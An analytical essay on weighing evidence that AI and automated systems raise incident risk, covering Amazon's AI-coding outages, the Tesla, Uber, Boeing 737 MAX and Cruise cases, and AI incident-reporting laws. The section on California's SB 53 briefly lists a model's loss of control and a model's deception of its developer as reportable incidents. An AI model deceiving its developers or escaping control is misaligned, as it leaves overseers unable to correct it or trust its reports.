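According to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, in March Amazon stood by its earlier statement that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but it gave no data that would let outsiders check this.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely Amazon was to detect an increase in incidents if there was one. Suppose we think AI tools are equally likely to double the incident rate or leave it unchanged, and Amazon runs a check that has a 5% false alarm rate and finds nothing. If the check had a 20% chance of detecting a doubling, the probability of a doubling falls from 50% to 46%. If it had a 90% chance, the probability falls to about 10%. Amazon has far more data than outsiders, so a careful comparison could be very informative, but the company has not said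 whether it made one.

### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders could judge the effect of AI tools much better if a company published the following:

1. **All serious incidents**, including those without AI, for at least two years before the tools arrived and for the whole period since. The definition of "serious" should stay the same throughout.
2. **The number of changes to live systems each month**, with the share that AI wrote, the share in which AI only gave advice, and the share made without AI. Ideally, the company would list risky and routine systems separately.
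3. **AI's role in the change behind each incident**, using the same categories as for the changes. If the company counts an engineer who asked for advice as using AI when nothing fails, it has to do so when something does.
4. **The dates of other important events**, such as job cuts, new suppliers and tighter review rules, along with the date each team received the tools.
5. **Near misses**, such as blocked deletions and emergency reversals, for changes made with and without AI.
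6. **A full account of the worst incidents**, including the task, the permissions, the approvals and the agent's logs.

A company may not want competitors to know how much software it ships. But it can show whether AI-assisted changes are riskier without revealing any totals. Let q be the share of change-related incidents that began with an AI-assisted change, and s the share of all changes that were AI-assisted. The rate ratio per change is

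[q / (1 − q)] / [s / (1 − s)]

If 40% of changes were AI-assisted and those changes caused a quarter of the incidents, an AI-assisted change was half as likely as any other to cause an incident. This is the ratio of AI-assisted to other incidents (1/3) divided by the ratio of AI-assisted to other changes (2/3). To estimate the total effect, outsiders would also need to know how the number of incidents changed over time. The company could publish this as an index, with the first month set to 100.

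With one AI-assisted incident out of four, the 95% interval for this ratio would run from about 0.01 to 6, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 out of 400, it would run from 0.40 to 0.63. Amazon probably has enough incidents for the narrower estimate, since its engineers described handling urgent ones every day. The estimate would still need adjusting for the kinds of work engineers give to AI.

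If Amazon published incidents and changes for the 335 systems in the 90-day reset and for similar systems outside it, analysts could compare how each group's incident rate changed. They could also check whether the extra review reduced failures more for AI-assisted changes than for others. But Amazon chose the 335 systems because they were critical, perhaps just after an unusually bad period, so the comparison would need a long record from before March.

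## How regulators have acted on the first few failures

Regulators can demand records that companies won't give to journalists, but they usually have to decide after one or two failures, which is too few for a clear statistical result. Reliably detecting a doubled failure rate takes about 70 failures.

### Acting before the risk is proved

Let p be the probability that a deployment raised risk, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid if the risk was in fact raised. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × L is greater than C, which means

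p > C / L

A pause that costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 5 is worthwhile when the probability that the deployment raised risk is above 20%. The invented firm's posteriors for a tripled risk, 77% per month and 31% per change, both exceed that threshold. A regulator who paused ten deployments, each with a 31% chance of having raised risk, would expect about seven of the pauses to be mistaken. The ten pauses would still be worthwhile, because they would cost 10 and avoid expected losses of 15.5.

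L includes only the harm the action would prevent. If a company has already stopped using its AI, or a fix will arrive next week, L is small and the threshold is high. Less burdensome measures have lower thresholds. A regulator might need a probability of 40% to justify a six-month ban, but only 2% to justify demanding the logs.

The harm from a needless pause is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people it hurt. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, about three more injury crashes would happen for every million miles that people drove in place of its cars. A regulator who stopped such a service after one frightening crash could cause more injuries than the pause prevented.

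Needless pauses also give companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose reporting an incident leads to a pause that costs a company $10 million, and regulators discover only 5% of hidden incidents. Hiding an incident is then cheaper on average unless being caught costs more than $200 million. A regulator who pauses a deployment after every report may therefore soon receive fewer reports, even if the technology is no safer.

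### Tesla's Autosteer

In May 2016, a Tesla driver died in Florida when the car, steering itself in Autopilot mode, hit a lorry crossing the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, and its closing report in January 2017, *ODI Resume* (2017), found no defect. The report also compared the rate of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, and found that the rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent".

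Fortune (2017) cited this as support for Elon Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives. But the report gave no crash counts or mileage, so outsiders could not check the figure. According to the report's footnotes, the rates cover all miles driven after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation.

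Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm, sued for the data and received it in November 2018, 641 days after first asking. Its *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows how NHTSA got its result. The agency had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it, a drop from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles. These counts are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

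The problem was missing mileage. For many cars, Tesla had supplied one odometer reading from some time before Autosteer was installed and another from some time after, and NHTSA ignored the miles driven between the two. Another 14,260 cars had no earlier reading, so NHTSA counted none of their miles before Autosteer but still counted their 15 crashes from that period. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high, and most of the missing miles seem to have come from the period before Autosteer.

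Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had an exact odometer reading at installation. Among those cars, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 1.0 to 2.5.

We can add the 8,881 cars with a gap between their two readings. The gaps total about 59 million miles, and the result depends on which period those miles belong to.

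| Where the missing miles go | Crashes per million miles before | Crashes per million miles after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All after Autosteer | 1.05 | 0.62 | down 41% |
| Half to each period | 0.72 | 0.75 | up 4% |
| All before Autosteer | 0.55 | 0.94 | up 71% |

The data therefore can't show whether crashes became more or less common. Quality Control Systems Corp. is cautious about the 59% rise too. Cars that crashed badly enough to be scrapped before Autosteer arrived are missing from the data, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. Tesla had also switched on automatic emergency braking before Autosteer, which could make the later period look safer.

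NHTSA could have found most of this in 2017, because it had the spreadsheet. Crashes in cars with no recorded miles should have been a warning. The agency could also have asked for data on Teslas of the same age that never received Autopilot, to use as a control group. Readers without the spreadsheet could tell only that NHTSA had reported a before-and-after difference with no control group.

NHTSA's decision to close the investigation did not depend on the 40% figure. The agency had looked for a design defect, and it said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. But the figure made a decision not to act look like evidence of safety. By 2018, NHTSA was calling its own crash-rate assessment "cursory". A later NHTSA investigation of Autopilot covered 956 crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on driver attention. Neither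 event shows what NHTSA should have concluded from the 2017 data.

### Uber's fatal crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests at once. Eight days later, Governor Doug Ducey, who had encouraged such testing in Arizona, suspended the company's permission to test there.

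Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles. At the human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 0.03 deaths over that distance. One death would be about seven times as probable if Uber's cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers than if they were equally deadly. That would raise a 10% prior for the tenfold risk to about 45%.

The death was weaker evidence about self-driving cars in general, because Waymo had driven about 5 million miles by then without a fatal crash. If both companies' cars were as safe as human drivers, they would still have had about an 8% chance of at least one death in their combined 8 million miles.

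Ducey also had evidence about how the crash happened. Police had released video in which the car did not appear to slow down and the safety driver was looking away from the road, so both had failed in a situation that any city driver will meet. The New York Times had reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions by its safety drivers.

Pausing a test programme causes little disruption because few people depend on the cars for transport, so little evidence was needed to justify it. Arizona also let other companies keep testing, which fits the evidence because most of it concerned Uber specifically.

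Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board later found stronger reasons for concern. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but it had not been designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving. The suspension was reasonable even though Ducey did not know this in March.

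### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX case is an unusually well-documented example of a regulator estimating risk after one failure of an automated system, though the system was not AI. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent wrong readings to the aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

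The FAA, the US aviation regulator, received an analysis of the flight recorder on 4 November and issued an emergency directive three days later. By its own account (FAA, 2022), the same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that flight's crew had switched off the system that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The agency concluded that an average crew could cope using existing procedures. The directive told pilots how to respond but, as FlightGlobal reported, did not mention MCAS.

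#### What 15 crashes meant

On 3 December, FAA staff completed a quantitative risk assessment. According to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, they projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency's rules required at least a directive if the expected number of crashes was above 0.02. The FAA had already issued a directive, and the aircraft kept flying.

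The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* calls this gambling with the public's safety. But the forecast of 15 crashes assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for about 30 years with no fix. In December 2018, the FAA had to decide whether fewer than 400 aircraft should fly until Boeing changed the software, which it expected by July 2019. According to FlightGlobal, FAA Administrator Steve Dickson, who took office after both crashes, said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing should make the change.

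If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months before the fix add up to roughly 233 aircraft-years, so the analysis implied about 0.025 expected crashes in that period, or a chance of about 1 in 40.

That estimate depended on the assumption that only 1% of crews would fail to respond correctly. The table shows how the estimate changes with that percentage, assuming the number of crashes rises in proportion.

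| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes before the fix | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 71% |

These figures are approximate. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) gives 12 April as the planned date for the fix, and using that date would roughly halve the expected numbers.

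#### How good was the 1% assumption?

The FAA had very little evidence for a failure rate of 1%. On the two Lion Air flights with the faulty sensor, one crew had landed and the other had crashed. Two flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they don't suggest 1%. Those crews had not read the new directive, so the FAA was in effect assuming that the directive would greatly reduce the rate.

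Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian how he had chosen a similar number for a different assessment. He asked several FAA pilots, got very different answers and settled on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that’s really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA.

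Even without the simulator test, the FAA could have calculated the risk for several failure rates and seen that the decision depended on a number nobody had measured. It could have demanded data on pilots' reactions, required simulator training or told crews more about MCAS, all of which would have cost less than grounding the fleet. Instead, in February 2019 its safety chief was still describing the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

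#### After the second crash

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The December analysis had assumed that 1 in 100 crews would fail to respond correctly. If that was right, the chance of an MCAS crash between the analysis's completion and that date was about 1%, compared with about 37% if half of all crews would fail. The second crash was therefore strong evidence against the assumption, provided that MCAS had caused it.

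The FAA waited to ground the aircraft until 13 March, when satellite tracking data and wreckage from the site had suggested a link with the Lion Air crash. Some of its engineers had wanted to ground it sooner, while the investigation continued. NBC San Diego reported that one engineer's preliminary estimate implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Managers did not review the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data.

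At that rate, the chance of another crash in three days was about 1.4% if the whole fleet kept flying. With about 190 people killed in each crash, that amounts to between two and three expected deaths. Some other countries grounded the aircraft earlier. They had less evidence of a common cause, but a few days without one aircraft type did little harm compared with a third crash.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process but, according to HSToday's summary, lacked measurements of how pilots react in unusual situations. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which Congress had ordered, recommended guidance on how to handle uncertain inputs. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the National Academies committee.

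### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for the public to use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video.

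The crash was weak evidence of Cruise's overall crash rate. The company's driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, and Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that was right, a fleet with this fault could still have been safer than human drivers overall.

The full video showed how Cruise's software behaved after a collision. Other Cruise cars ran the same software and might do the same with someone trapped underneath. The DMV did not need to estimate a crash rate before requiring Cruise to correct that behaviour, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to update their software.

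Withholding information was also evidence. If a company with serious safety problems would hide an embarrassing detail 30% of the time, and a company without them 6% of the time, discovering the omission would multiply the odds of serious problems by five. It should also reduce a regulator's confidence in the company's other reports, and Cruise's apparently good record depended partly on data that Cruise had supplied.

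A company that expects to lose its permit for any serious crash has a reason to hide the next one. Regulators can avoid some of this harm by suspending permits mainly for concealment, which gives companies a reason to report crashes.

A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video for regulators but had internet problems, and that they had failed to describe the dragging aloud. This makes deliberate deception at the meeting less certain, but it doesn't excuse not mentioning the most important fact. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to NHTSA, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

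### What companies now have to report

In the Cruise case, state and federal rules already required the company to report crashes. Similar duties now exist for some other AI systems, but most cover only extreme events. None of the four main rules below requires companies to report exposure along with incidents.

#### The EU's causal test

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of its AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

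The definition of a serious incident covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly". If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has still indirectly led to any resulting harm. A provider therefore couldn't avoid reporting an incident merely by calling it user error, which is how Amazon described its outages. But the provider is the first to judge whether there is a causal link, and it has an interest in finding none.

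The test is whether the system caused a particular incident, not whether it makes such incidents more common. A hospital system that prevents 100 deaths and causes one would produce one report, while a system that slightly increases a common kind of harm might produce none, because nobody would have reason to suspect it in any particular case.

The European Commission published draft guidance on these duties in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed the main high-risk rules. These rules now apply from December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas and from August 2028 for a second group (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Because Article 73 covers only high-risk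 systems, it will probably produce few reports before then.

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In November 2026, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not require authorities to combine incident reports or share them with the public. The Act also requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, but does not specify how they should analyse the data.

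#### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced AI models since January 2026. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
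- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last category is unusual because it requires no harm, so the state can learn about near misses. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

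New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. An earlier version defined incidents by harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Sidhu and colleagues report that the amended Act instead adopts California's definition. Neither state has to publish individual reports, although California must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

These laws would cover few of the failures that people argue about. An outage like Amazon's in December 2025, which involved a coding agent but hurt nobody, would not qualify as a critical safety incident.

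#### Reporting without a causal test

In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash can qualify if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system contributed. Companies therefore can't leave out a crash by blaming another driver, and a crash can still qualify if the driver switched the system off just before impact.

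NHTSA publishes crash records, but not the miles driven. Its first release of driver-assistance data, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had far more cars on the road with such a system, and its cars could send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer to complain. Its higher count therefore doesn't show that its system was more dangerous than its rivals'. NHTSA warned against using the counts to compare manufacturers.

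| Rule | What triggers a report | Exposure reported with incidents? | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm with an established or reasonably likely link to a high-risk system | No | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | One of four critical safety incidents | No | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same kinds of incident as in California | No | No duty to publish individual reports |
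| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | A qualifying crash with the system in use shortly beforehand | No | Individual crash records |

Unlike these four, California's older rules for testing self-driving cars require companies to report miles driven as well as collisions. A similar rule for coding agents could require companies to report all serious outages and the number of changes made with and without agents, so nobody would have to decide whether AI was to blame before reporting an outage.
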